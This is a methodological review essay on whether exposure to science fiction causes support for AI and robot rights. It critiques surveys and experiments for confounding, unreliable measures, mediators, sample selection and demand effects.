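| People use AIs as research subjects | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Advocacy for AI rights is necessary | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| AI welfare is an important social issue | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| People exploit AIs for their labour | 0.20 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| People treat AIs cruelly | 0.23 | 0.04 (not significant) |
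| Reducing the share of unhappy AIs is important | 0.26 | 0.04 (not significant) |

The drop doesn't show that most of the relationship was spurious. Exposure correlated with mind attribution at 0.40, and part of the claim about science fiction is that stories change attitudes by leading people to attribute minds to machines. Holding mind attribution fixed in a regression removes any effect that works this way, along with differences unrelated to stories. The published figures don't separate the two.

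The choice of outcomes is a bigger limitation, because people can forecast that AI welfare will be an important issue without caring about it. The strongest adjusted link was between exposure and the forecast that people would experiment on sentient AIs, and exposure may simply have made that future easier to picture. The item closest to a measure of moral concern was about reducing the share of unhappy AIs, and exposure didn't predict it once the other predictors were in the model. With 2,401 respondents, the survey was large enough to detect a large effect.

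Pauketat and colleagues also found that people with more exposure felt slightly less threatened by AI (a correlation of −0.08). The correlation is too small to matter much, but it should have been positive if most of what these people saw and read had frightened them.

### Comparing the results

The table lists the main results on moral consideration, mind attribution and rights, along with the forecasts closest to them. All the respondents were American. The coefficients are not directly comparable because each depends on what else the researchers held fixed. The largest figures come from measures specifically about science fiction, as one would expect if fiction matters more than news or gadgets. But they also come from the less representative samples and from models with fewer attitudes held fixed, so the pattern could have arisen even if fiction has no special role.

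| Study | Sample | Exposure measure | Outcome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes | 278 people in environmental causes or medical ethics, 1992 | Science fiction consumption | Human rights for a harmless thinking computer | r = 0.41; β = 0.30 |
| Hughes | Same | Same | Animal rights | r = 0.14; β = 0.25 |
| Pauketat and Anthis | 283 people from Prolific | Fan identity, four items | Mind attribution, future machines | β = 0.30 |
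| Pauketat and Anthis | Same | Same | Moral exclusion of machines | β = −0.36 |
| Pauketat and Anthis | Same | Same | Moral expansiveness | β = 0.07 (not significant) |
| Pauketat and Anthis | Same | Same | Support for listed rights; intention to campaign | Positive; among the strongest predictors |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2021 | 1,232 adults, nationally representative | Exposure to AI narratives, information and devices | Six indices of moral consideration | Predicted five of the six |
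| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 supplement | 1,099 adults, nationally representative | "I am a sci-fi fan" | Bill of rights for sentient AIs | Positive correlation |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2021 and 2023 | 2,401 adults, nationally representative | Exposure to AI narratives, information and devices | Forecast that AI rights advocacy will be necessary | r = 0.34; β = 0.10 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2021 and 2023 | Same | Same | Importance of reducing the share of unhappy AIs | r = 0.26; β = 0.04 (not significant) |

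## What a correlation can and cannot show

A correlation can be useful even when nobody knows its cause. A campaign for AI welfare could look for supporters among science fiction fans whether or not fiction had shaped their views. But the claim that fiction shapes those views is causal, and it implies that the same people would have cared less about machines if they had watched and read less science fiction.

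In the film survey by Riek and colleagues, participants who had seen more of the 12 robot films on the checklist had less negative attitudes on NARS (r = −0.281). With 287 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to −0.38, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But film viewing accounts for only about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Even if watching the films were proven to improve attitudes, that effect would concern unease about robots, not support for their rights.

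### Whether the content of the films matters

Riek and colleagues found that people who had seen more robot films had warmer attitudes towards robots, whether the films were positive or negative. If films persuaded people through their content, hostile portrayals should have made viewers colder. Riek and colleagues relate the result to the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact theory, which holds that people become less prejudiced against a group as they meet more of its members. On this view, seeing a hostile robot such as the Terminator still counts as contact. But the result fits equally well with the idea that people who already like robots choose to see films about them, including films in which the robots are hostile.

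The films are sorted too roughly to settle whether their content matters. Besides *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, the negative list includes *I, Robot*, in which one of the main heroes is a robot. If some of the "negative" films are sympathetic to robots, content may still matter.

*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) found a similar pattern among 379 older adults with an average age of 66. Those who could recall more robots from the media were less anxious about robots. People who recalled human-like robots, or robots that aroused more sympathy, also had more positive attitudes, as one would expect if content matters. However, people who are fond of robots probably remember more of them, and more sympathetically. A single survey therefore can't establish Waddell's claim, in Penn State's announcement of the results, that recalling more portrayals "actually led to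 more positive attitudes on robots".

Riek and colleagues also tested each film separately, holding the other 11 fixed. They reported significant links with warmer attitudes for *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, all from the positive list. But with 12 tests, there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck. They say they Bonferroni corrected all the tests, which usually means multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, but the published F statistics suggest that they did not.

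| Film | F (1, 274) | p-value implied by F | p-value after correction for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bicentennial Man* | 4.97 | 0.027 | 0.32 |
| *Moon* | 4.19 | 0.042 | 0.50 |
| *Wall-E* | 3.87 | 0.050 | 0.60 |

The paper gives the first two p-values as below 0.05 and the third as equal to 0.05, which matches the uncorrected column. A film would have needed an F above 8 to remain significant after the correction. All three films came from the positive list, which is still mildly interesting, but three films drawn at random from the 12 would all come from that list about one time in 11.

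### How strong a third factor would have to be

A confounder is a third factor that influences both science fiction exposure and attitudes, producing a correlation between them. Riek and colleagues suggest one: people who enjoy science fiction films may find it easier to imagine a future with robots because they were already interested in technology. The survey didn't measure this interest, but we can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result.

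A partial correlation estimates how closely two things would be related among people who were equal on a third. If *r* is the correlation between viewing and attitudes, *a* the correlation between the confounder and viewing, and *b* the correlation between the confounder and attitudes, then

partial correlation = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

The example is easier to follow with the sign of the NARS correlation flipped, so that higher scores mean warmer attitudes and *r* is 0.281. Suppose that interest in technology correlates with viewing at *a* = 0.5 and with attitudes at *b* = 0.4. The partial correlation is then (0.281 − 0.20) / √(0.75 × 0.84), or about 0.10. The table shows this and three other possibilities, all with illustrative values of *a* and *b*.

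| Confounder's correlation with viewing (*a*) | Confounder's correlation with attitudes (*b*) | Partial correlation between viewing and attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

In the last row, people who had seen more films would have slightly colder attitudes than equally interested people who had seen fewer. So a positive correlation doesn't even guarantee that the films' effect is positive.

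A single factor would need strong correlations with both science fiction exposure and attitudes, such as 0.53 with each, to explain the whole link. In Hughes's 1992 survey, science fiction consumption correlated with liking technology at only 0.26. If the same figure held here, interest in technology would need an impossible correlation of more than 1 with attitudes to explain the whole link. It could still explain part of the link, and age, gender and openness to new experiences could explain more. Riek and colleagues' overall correlation doesn't adjust for any of these factors.

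### Controlling for something that is hard to measure

Asking people how interested they are in technology and controlling for their answers removes the confounding effect of that interest only to the extent that the answers measure it accurately. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise in hot weather, so they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33, because the ratings measure the temperature imprecisely.

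The same thing could easily happen with robot films. Suppose that interest in technology correlates at 0.53 with both viewing and attitudes, and explains the entire link between them. Westfall and Yarkoni regard a reliability of about 0.4 as fairly typical for a single question. If a survey measured interest with one such question, the answers would correlate with viewing and attitudes at only about 0.34, and controlling for them would leave a partial correlation of 0.19 between viewing and attitudes. In a sample of 287 that is statistically significant, and a researcher might conclude that films matter "over and above" interest in technology. If the survey instead measured interest with a scale that had a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation would be only 0.07.

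Larger samples make false conclusions of this kind more likely, because even a small spurious association left after statistical control can become statistically significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 3,000 people, correlations of 0.3 and reliabilities of 0.4, researchers would wrongly find an independent effect 48% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false findings are most common when reliability is moderate, which would mean that a moderately reliable measure of a confounder could produce more false findings than a very unreliable one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this result to an assumption that the exposure and the confounder are measured equally reliably. If only the confounder's reliability varies, a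 more reliable measure of it always leaves less spurious association after adjustment.

In a February 2024 survey, 1,015 US adults reported how closely they followed news about science and about technology, a fairly good stand-in for interest in technology. The two answers correlated at 0.67, which implies a reliability of about 0.8 for their average. Respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction and how immersed they felt while watching, a measure of transportation. The outcomes were support for developing two speculative technologies, mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable).

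| Measure | Support for mind uploading | Support for terraforming |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation with science fiction viewing | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Coefficient for viewing | 0.27 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Coefficient for transportation | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.20 |
| Coefficient for science and technology news | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Each coefficient is the difference in support, on a scale from 0 to 4, associated with one extra point on a predictor that runs from 0 to 3. The model also included age, gender, politics, religion, education, income, ethnicity and total viewing of films and television. Someone who watched science fiction nearly every day would score about 0.8 points higher on support for mind uploading than a similar person who rarely watched it. This is equivalent to a β of about 0.20, roughly half the raw correlation.

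Science fiction viewing predicted support for mind uploading even among people who followed technology news equally closely, and the remaining association seems too large to be easily explained by error in measuring how closely they followed it. Total film and television viewing had almost no correlation with support for either technology, so the link isn't just a matter of how much people watch. But following the news is only one sign of an interest in technology. Someone who wants to live forever might watch a lot of science fiction and support mind uploading without reading any technology news.

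The contrast between viewing and transportation is less informative than it looks. Infrequent viewers automatically got a transportation score of zero, so the two measures overlap and are hard to separate in a regression. When the researchers combined viewing's direct link to support with its indirect link through transportation, viewing predicted support for both technologies.

These outcomes also differ considerably from support for robot rights. A person could support mind uploading because they want to live in a computer, without considering how anyone would treat the minds already there. Another person could oppose it because they expect uploaded minds to suffer.

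### Ways to underestimate the effect

Controlling for more factors can also hide a real effect, as holding mind attribution fixed may have done in the analysis of AIMS forecasts. Suppose robot films made people interested in technology, and this interest made them warmer towards robots. Interest in technology would then be a mediator, a step through which the films have their effect. With the illustrative correlations of 0.5 and 0.4, about 0.17 of the 0.281 would come through interest and 0.11 would be direct. A researcher who controlled for interest would report a β of 0.11 and miss more than half of the films' effect.

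The data can't show which explanation is right. Zoh and colleagues point out that if you reverse the arrow between the exposure and the third factor, turning a confounder into a mediator, the correlations and the statistical test stay the same. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* advises against controlling for mediators, but researchers have to use other knowledge to decide which factors are mediators. The safest controls are factors that films couldn't have changed, such as age or parents' education. Interest in technology would be a better control if someone had measured it before people saw the films. For example, a study could ask ten-year-olds about their hobbies and survey them again as adults.

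Surveys may also miss part of fiction's effect because people with no direct exposure still pick up its ideas. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, only 15 of whom said they liked science fiction. When asked for a very negative future involving AI and robots, many students named films or series such as *Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*. About a third used a well-known title as shorthand, expecting the interviewer to understand it. Vicsek and Pinter note that these images spread through memes, stock photos and conversation to people who have never seen the films.

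Someone who ticks none of the 12 films on a checklist may therefore still have absorbed a lot of robot fiction. If, hypothetically, all of this fiction together raised support for robot rights by 0.5 standard deviations, and people who never watch any got 60% of the effect second-hand, a perfect comparison of viewers with non-viewers would find a difference of only 0.2 standard deviations. Second-hand exposure could also have the opposite effect from the films themselves, since the students most readily pictured machines attacking or ruling people.

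### People who choose the genre

Attitudes may also affect viewing, which would be reverse causation. People who find robots creepy have a good reason to avoid films that feature them, which could account for part of Riek and colleagues' result. This explanation is less convincing for robot rights, because few people are likely to have opinions on the subject strong enough to determine what they watch. It is more likely that a broader taste, such as a fascination with unusual minds, acts as a confounder by drawing people both to the genre and to the idea of rights for machines.

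Researchers can test for both by studying people who didn't choose what they watched. If a school shows *Wall-E* to some classes and a film without robots to others, for reasons unrelated to the pupils, the pupils' existing attitudes can't explain which film they saw. Randomised film studies do the same under tighter control. Researchers can also measure attitudes first and see whether they predict later viewing.

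Fan identity makes the direction of causation even harder to work out, because people can become fans through the stories, their friends or the pleasure of dressing up. Researchers could compare fans with non-fans who watch and read just as much science fiction. If the fans were still much more supportive of machine rights, the amount of fiction they consumed couldn't explain the difference. Fiction could still have had an effect, though, because the fans might have paid closer attention to the same stories.

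Some scales make this comparison impossible. In *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?*, Wu, Zhou and Zhang (2022) surveyed 570 adults in China. They measured science fiction engagement with eight items on consumption, familiarity and interest, including "I often think about what machines are going to be like in the future." Engagement correlated at 0.45 with identification with all humanity, which means feeling a bond with people everywhere and caring about what happens to them. Controlling for age, gender, education, income and time spent abroad hardly changed the correlation. The item about machines matters little when the outcome is concern for humanity, but in a study of robot rights it would make interest in machines, the suspected confounder, part of the measure of exposure.

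### One questionnaire for both answers

In nearly all these surveys, people report their exposure and their attitudes in one sitting, so a habit of agreeing with statements can inflate both scores. To test for this, Wu and colleagues checked whether a single factor explained most of the variation in people's answers. The largest factor explained 20%, well below the usual cut-off of 50%, and they concluded that there was no problem. This is weak reassurance, because a response habit can explain far less than half of the variation and still inflate one correlation.

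Their data contain a hint of such a habit. They also measured open-minded thinking, but dropped two items that open-minded people would agree with, so the scale depended more on rejecting statements such as "One should disregard evidence that conflicts with one's established beliefs". People who tend to agree with any statement would score low on this scale and high on the other two. Open-mindedness correlated negatively with both science fiction engagement (−0.13) and identification with humanity (−0.12), although one might expect open-minded people to score higher on both. These correlations are small, however, and a response habit would have to correlate at about 0.67 with both engagement and identification to produce the whole 0.45 correlation between them.

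Riek and colleagues' survey has less of this problem. People ticked films on a list instead of agreeing with statements, and most NARS items express discomfort with robots. People who tend to agree with any statement would therefore look more negative about robots, and if they also ticked more films, this would have hidden part of the correlation. A stronger design would measure exposure using a different source, such as streaming records, or separate the questions about viewing and attitudes by several weeks.

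### Who answers the survey

Riek and colleagues recruited 132 of their participants in June 2010 at Secret Cinema, a London event where people buy tickets without knowing which film they will see, then come in costume and explore sets full of actors before the screening. That month's film was *Blade Runner*, about a man who hunts artificial humans. One of the researchers was exhibiting a robot that mimicked faces, and visitors filled in the questionnaire before they entered the room with the robot. The other 155 participants took part online later that year, after hearing about the survey by word of mouth or seeing it on a university bulletin board, Facebook or the classified-advertising site Gumtree.

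Combining two such different groups can create a correlation that exists in neither. Suppose film viewing had no link with attitudes within either group, but the Secret Cinema visitors averaged one standard deviation higher on both viewing and warmth towards robots. The combined sample would show a correlation of about 0.20. The gap would have to be about 1.25 standard deviations on both measures to produce the full 0.281. That is a very large difference, so pooling may have inflated the result but probably doesn't explain all of it. Calculating the correlation separately in each group would show whether the link holds without pooling.

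Unusual samples can also hide a real link. Some people might go to Secret Cinema because they love films, and others because they love novelty. Visitors who have seen few films would then mostly be novelty lovers. If novelty lovers also like robots, the visitors who have seen the fewest films would be unusually warm towards robots, which would weaken the correlation between seeing films and liking robots. Statisticians call attendance a *collider* here because two separate causes influence it. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* treats using unrepresentative samples as a subtle version of controlling for the wrong variable.

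Online panels raise the same concern. In the 2024 AIMS comparison, Pauketat and colleagues found that people from Prolific, which also supplied Pauketat and Anthis's participants, had more exposure to AI than a representative sample but less moral concern for it. The Prolific group averaged 1.90 on the question about reading and watching AI material, compared with 1.43 in the representative sample, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29%. They averaged 2.51 on an index of moral concern for different kinds of AI, compared with 2.94, and attributed less mind to current AI systems (41 out of 100, compared with 46).

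Among individuals, more exposure to AI went with more moral concern for it, although these averages alone could suggest that exposure makes people care less. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap between the two groups followed from their differing characteristics. Based on exposure alone, the Prolific group should have scored about 0.04 points higher on moral concern, but it scored 0.43 points lower. All the characteristics in the model, including age, sex, income and politics, together explained only 4% of that gap.

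Some unmeasured factor therefore separates people on Prolific from other Americans, and it affects moral concern about ten times as much as the gap in exposure does. Correlations found on Prolific could still be right, because this factor changes the link between exposure and concern only if it lowers the scores of heavy and light consumers by different amounts. Researchers could check by estimating the link separately in each sample, and the Sentience Institute has made both datasets public.

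### Following the same people over time

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether the fiction or the attitude came first. *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later project in China by Fuzhong Wu and Zheng Zhang, two of the researchers behind the 2022 survey. They surveyed 543 college students three times over two months. Each time, the students reported how much science fiction they had recently consumed, how often they felt awe and how strongly they identified with humanity.

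Students who consumed more science fiction later felt more awe, which predicted increases in identification with humanity. But students who already identified strongly with humanity also tended to consume more science fiction in the following month. A one-off survey would have combined both processes into a single correlation, which a reader could have attributed entirely to the fiction.

An invented example shows how repeated measurement helps. Suppose science fiction engagement correlates at 0.45 with identification in the first month, and identification correlates at 0.70 with itself a month later. If engagement has no further influence, it should correlate with later identification at about 0.45 × 0.70, or 0.32. If researchers find 0.40 instead, the β for engagement, with earlier identification held fixed, is (0.40 − 0.45 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.45²), or about 0.11. This is much smaller than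 0.45, but it is better evidence of an effect because it measures how engagement relates to change in identification.

This still doesn't prove causation. The first measurement of identification contains error, so controlling for it leaves some spurious correlation, as with the ratings of heat. Some students may also have been growing more curious about the wider world, which could increase both their interest in science fiction and their concern for humanity.

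Wu and Zhang therefore also ran two experiments, randomly assigning nearly 1,000 people in total to read a science fiction story, a realistic story on the same theme, or nothing. In one experiment, people in the science fiction story fled an asteroid, while those in the realistic story fled a wildfire. Readers of the science fiction reported more awe and identified more strongly with humanity than the other groups. The experiments and the panel are more convincing together than alone, because random assignment rules out preexisting differences between the groups, while the panel suggests that something similar happens in daily life.

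The result may not apply to machines. A story about humanity uniting against robots could make people feel closer to all humans but more distant from robots. Wu and colleagues list threats from robots and aliens among the themes through which science fiction might bring people together.

None of the surveys on machine rights described so far followed the same people over time. AIMS repeats its questions but recruits a new sample for each wave, so it tracks national opinion rather than changes in individuals. A panel study could measure viewing, fan identity, mind attribution and support for robot rights before and after the release of a major film about a sympathetic robot. People who choose to see the film may already differ from those who don't, so it would be better to compare viewers with people who had planned to see it but couldn't get there.

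## Experiments that assign people a film or a story

Randomly assigning people to watch a robot film or not tends to balance the groups even on traits that nobody measured, which statistical controls can't do. But no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to robot fiction or a comparison without it and then measured their support for robot rights. In the closest experiments, researchers either assigned fiction and measured something else, such as comfort around robots, or measured support for rights or moral consideration after people had read a short non-fiction text or a bare description of an AI.

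### What a coin toss doesn't settle

These experiments compare two groups, so interpreting the result depends on what the comparison group watched. Suppose people who see *Wall-E* are warmer towards robots afterwards than people who see a documentary about glaciers. The robots in the film might be the reason, or a funny, touching cartoon might have put its viewers in a generous mood. If the comparison group had watched *Finding Nemo*, a similar cartoon without robots, mood would be a much weaker explanation.

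A single film also represents its genre poorly. If robot films raised support for robot rights by 0.1 standard deviations on average, but their effects varied from film to film with a standard deviation of 0.2, nearly a third of robot films would reduce support. Researchers who happened to pick one of those could be wrong about robot films in general even with a million participants. They would need about a dozen films, but published experiments typically use one.

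Participants who watch a film about a lovable robot and then get a questionnaire about robots can also easily guess what the researchers hope to find, and may answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A second questionnaire some weeks later helps a little, because people may have forgotten what they were supposed to think. It also shows whether the film did more than briefly change their mood.

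### A robot carer and a time machine

Appel, Krause and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments with a full-length film, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction* (2016). They randomly assigned students to watch *Robot and Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about three journalists who have to interview the inventor of a time machine. After exclusions, 29 people had seen the robot film and 27 the other. Their average age was 21, and 41 of the 56 were women.

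The control film was well chosen. Both films came out in 2012, run for just under 90 minutes and had the same IMDb rating. Viewers found them about equally absorbing, with transportation scores of 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7. But both are science fiction, so the experiment tests the effect of seeing a robot on screen. It can't show whether science fiction has a stronger effect than other genres.

After the film, the students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people. One scale measured how clear their concept of such robots was, with items such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". Another measured how well the robots fitted their principles and sense of self. The final outcome was willingness to use a service robot, for themselves in old age or for relatives who needed care.

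*Robot and Frank* made the concept much clearer. Its viewers scored one point higher than the control group on a scale from 1 to 5, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. When the students answered the same questions online an average of 16 days later, the gap was still 0.97 points. Willingness to use a robot hardly differed between the groups, with a gap of 0.16 points straight after the film (95% confidence interval roughly −0.34 to 0.66) and 0.12 points at the follow-up.

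Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect of the film on willingness. The film raised the clarity of the concept by 1.00 point. Each point of clarity was associated with a 0.38-point stronger link to the self, and each point of that link was associated with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.30 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.70). The model also includes other routes from the film to willingness, and multiplying the published coefficients along each one shows why the total effect is so much smaller.

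| Route from the film to willingness to use a robot | Straight after | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Through a clearer concept, then a stronger link to the self | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Through a clearer concept only | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Through the link to the self only | −0.24 | −0.32 |
| Direct | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Total reported | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The film's overall effect on the link to the self was about 0.08 points at first and zero two weeks later, when the negative route had cancelled the positive one. The negative coefficient was not statistically significant, so it may be noise, but the film's effect on willingness is also very uncertain. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology better can put some people off it, and that their sample may have been too small to detect an overall effect.

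The researchers randomly assigned students to films, but not to have a clear concept of robots or to feel that robots fitted with their principles, so the later steps in the chain are correlations with the same weaknesses as the survey results. A student who was already keen on robots would probably have scored high on all three scales whichever film they saw. The last step is especially doubtful, because the link to the self and willingness to use a robot correlated at 0.82 and were measured with nearly the same question. One scale measures whether people are reluctant to imagine service robots supporting the elderly, and the other measures whether they could imagine using one when they are old.

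The robust finding is therefore that students who watched *Robot and Frank*, in which a robot looks after an old man, could afterwards describe how a robot might do this. They could still do so two weeks later, although they had already answered the questions once and may have remembered their answers. The result has little to do with minds or moral consideration, and the film would be an odd choice for studying either, since the robot tells Frank that it isn't alive.

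The students also watched in groups of 5 to 18, but the published tests treat every student as independent. People in the same audience may have ended up with similar opinions, for example if one audience laughed at the robot and another sat in silence. In that case, 56 students provide less information than 56 people watching alone.

### A story before meeting an android

A year earlier, two members of the same team had tested the effect of fiction on 75 people who were about to meet a real robot. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015), some participants first read a short story, while others read a factual leaflet about the robot or nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did.

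The robot was Telenoid, a puppet-sized humanoid that transmits the voice, expressions and gestures of a human operator. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015) adds that the experiment took place at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Austria, and that Telenoid was the story's main character. The operator didn't know what each visitor had read, so couldn't have favored those who had read the story.

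The leaflet is the best feature of the design because it controls for the possibility that any information about a strange object makes it less strange. The story worked better than the leaflet, so something about the story must have mattered beyond introducing the robot. That could have been the plot, the character or the tone, because one story and one leaflet will differ in many ways.

Mara and Appel found that the story reduced eeriness partly by making Telenoid seem more human-like. This is a little surprising given the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. It holds that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots are almost human and suddenly seem creepy. A story that made Telenoid seem more human could therefore have made it creepier. As in the film study, though, only the reading was randomly assigned.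 Feeling at ease with Telenoid for some other reason may have led people to describe it as more human-like.

Seeing a robot as human-like is also different from attributing a mind to it, especially here, because visitors who talked to Telenoid were talking to a person through the robot, and anyone who sensed a mind behind it was right. The experiment is good evidence that a story can change how people feel about a robot they meet a few minutes later. But it concerns liking, and it doesn't show whether the readers would have felt differently about any other robot, or about Telenoid a month later.

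### Reminding people of killer robots

Both of these experiments used friendly robots. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young were interested in hostile ones, because opponents of autonomous weapons often call them "killer robots" and some supporters blame *The Terminator* for the public's fears. In an article for the site Good Authority, they describe a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked everyone which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards.

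The reminder made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger still if the film questions had come first. This applied only to the heaviest viewers.

The higher opposition among heavy viewers is a correlation, and confounders could explain it, as in any survey. The extra opposition among heavy viewers who got the reminder is better evidence because the order of the questions was random. But it comes from a small part of the sample. If the heaviest viewers were a tenth of it, the comparison would be between two groups of about 50 people, and researchers who look at enough subgroups tend to find an effect in one of them by chance. If the result is real, mentioning films can remind fans of ideas they have already absorbed, but it doesn't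 affect other people because they have no such ideas to recall.

A reminder is also a much weaker treatment than a film. The list of titles had no overall effect on people's views about weapons policy, but we can't infer much from that about how watching *The Terminator* would affect someone who had never seen it. Opposing autonomous weapons is also different from opposing robot rights, since a person can object to machines that kill people and still think it wrong to torment a machine.

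### Sympathy for one AI and views about all of them

In the experiment that comes closest to testing the claim, *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt randomly assigned 102 US college students to watch one, two or three parts of a story from the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas". In the first part, which lasts four and a half minutes, a digital copy of a woman's mind learns that she is now software in a smart home. In the second, a trainer breaks her resistance with weeks of sensory deprivation. In the third, she runs the household for the woman she was copied from.

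Students who saw all three parts felt more sympathy and concern for the copy than those who saw only the first. After Brandt controlled for how much students generally cared about other people's misfortunes, the version they saw explained about 8% of the remaining variation in concern.

Students' views about sentient AI as a whole did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.80). Brandt asked whether such an AI deserves not to be treated cruelly, whether humans should be able to own one and whether humanity would be better off with them. The ownership question is the closest to a question about rights in any of the fiction experiments. On average, students leaned slightly against ownership whichever version they watched, with a score of 3.10 on a six-point scale.

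So extra scenes of suffering increased students' feelings for one character without changing their principles. This is only weak evidence that sympathy for a film character doesn't turn into political support, because every student watched the first part, in which a terrified person discovers that someone else owns her. If that scene alone had persuaded the students that owning such a being is wrong, all three groups would have changed their views, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect. A group that watched no clip, or an unrelated one, would have solved this problem.

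The students' support for protection from cruelty may also have had little room to rise, since it already averaged 4.50 out of 6. Brandt removed 67 of the 169 people who started the survey because their answers were incomplete. If more of them gave up during the longer versions, perhaps because they found the sensory deprivation unbearable or boring, the remaining groups were no longer random.

A game might have a stronger effect than a clip, because players make decisions for a character instead of watching someone else make them. One of the four essays in Boch's *From Pixels to Principles* (2025) examines how interacting with android characters in narrative video games influences moral judgements and attitudes towards AI systems.

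### Persuading people without a plot

Reading for a minute or two can shift support for AI rights, even when the text has no characters. Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 Americans about 11 possible rights for robots or AI programs, showed them six to nine illustrated cards about legal personhood, and asked again. They randomly assigned each person to one of four sets of cards, which made different points. People spent an average of 98 seconds on the cards.

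| What the cards explained | People | Change in support (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Some non-humans, such as a river in New Zealand, already have legal rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| The law doesn't require an entity to be human to hold rights | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about the requirements for legal personhood | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other humans | 382 | 0.13 |

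Everyone saw some cards, so there is no untreated group to show how much answers would have changed anyway. Lima and colleagues think it unlikely that people changed their answers just because the researchers asked twice, partly because support rose so consistently across the rights. This argument is weak, because support would also rise consistently if people guessed that the researchers wanted it to.

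Comparing the sets of cards gives a better argument. People who read about rivers and corporations moved by 0.41 points on a scale from −2 to 2, while people who read about women, slaves and children moved by 0.13. Both groups answered twice and could guess the aim, so the difference of 0.28 points, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, probably comes from the content of the cards.

None of the cards gave people a reason to think that machines feel anything. The non-human examples had their largest effects on the rights to enter contracts, sue and be sued, and hold assets, which corporations already have. The cards didn't change support for protection from cruelty, which is the right closest to the lesson of a sympathetic robot film and the only one that people favoured at the start. A film and a card about a river might therefore both increase support for "robot rights" but affect almost entirely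 different rights. The changes were also modest enough that, on average, people still opposed the ten rights they had opposed at first.

Instead of showing people a film, other researchers have told them directly that an AI can feel or make its own decisions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an invented AI assistant. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure when a cool breeze blows through the room. In the autonomous version, Corion notices the breeze, decides to stop doing sums and reads about wind instead. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and demanded that it work overtime after the other workers could stop.

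The first two experiments tested autonomy and sentience separately. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between people who read that Corion had the capacity and those who read that it did not.

| Outcome | Autonomy (254 people) | Sentience (256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attributed to Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Agreement that people should treat AIs well | 0.44 | 0.24 (p = 0.054) |
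| Agreement that fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Belief that AIs may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

The effects on mind attribution are very large because participants had more or less read the answer in the text. The effects on moral consideration are more informative because the questions about treatment and fairness concerned AIs in general. Reading about one imaginary assistant changed what people thought AIs as a whole deserve. Fiction would also have to change people's views of AIs in general, because characters such as Data from Star Trek aren't real.

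Sentience raised mind attribution by 2.14 standard deviations and agreement about fairness by 0.26, about an eighth as much. If the same ratio held for films, one that raised mind attribution by 0.4 standard deviations would raise moral consideration by only about 0.05. The effect on moral consideration may be proportionally larger for films, for two reasons. Some of the difference between the two outcomes occurs because people rated one AI's mind but every AI's moral claims. Also, a reader who accepts for the sake of a questionnaire that Corion has feelings may not believe it the way an absorbed viewer does.

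The last two experiments combined the descriptions, with 741 and 1,451 people. Moral consideration was lowest when Corion had neither capacity, and either one alone was enough to raise it. This is evidence against the idea that people grant moral consideration only to things that can feel. It suggests that even a story about an unfeeling, scheming machine might increase moral consideration a little. However, autonomy also made AIs seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, while sentience did so only in the first experiment that tested it. Describing Corion as sentient increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in the next and had no effect in the largest.

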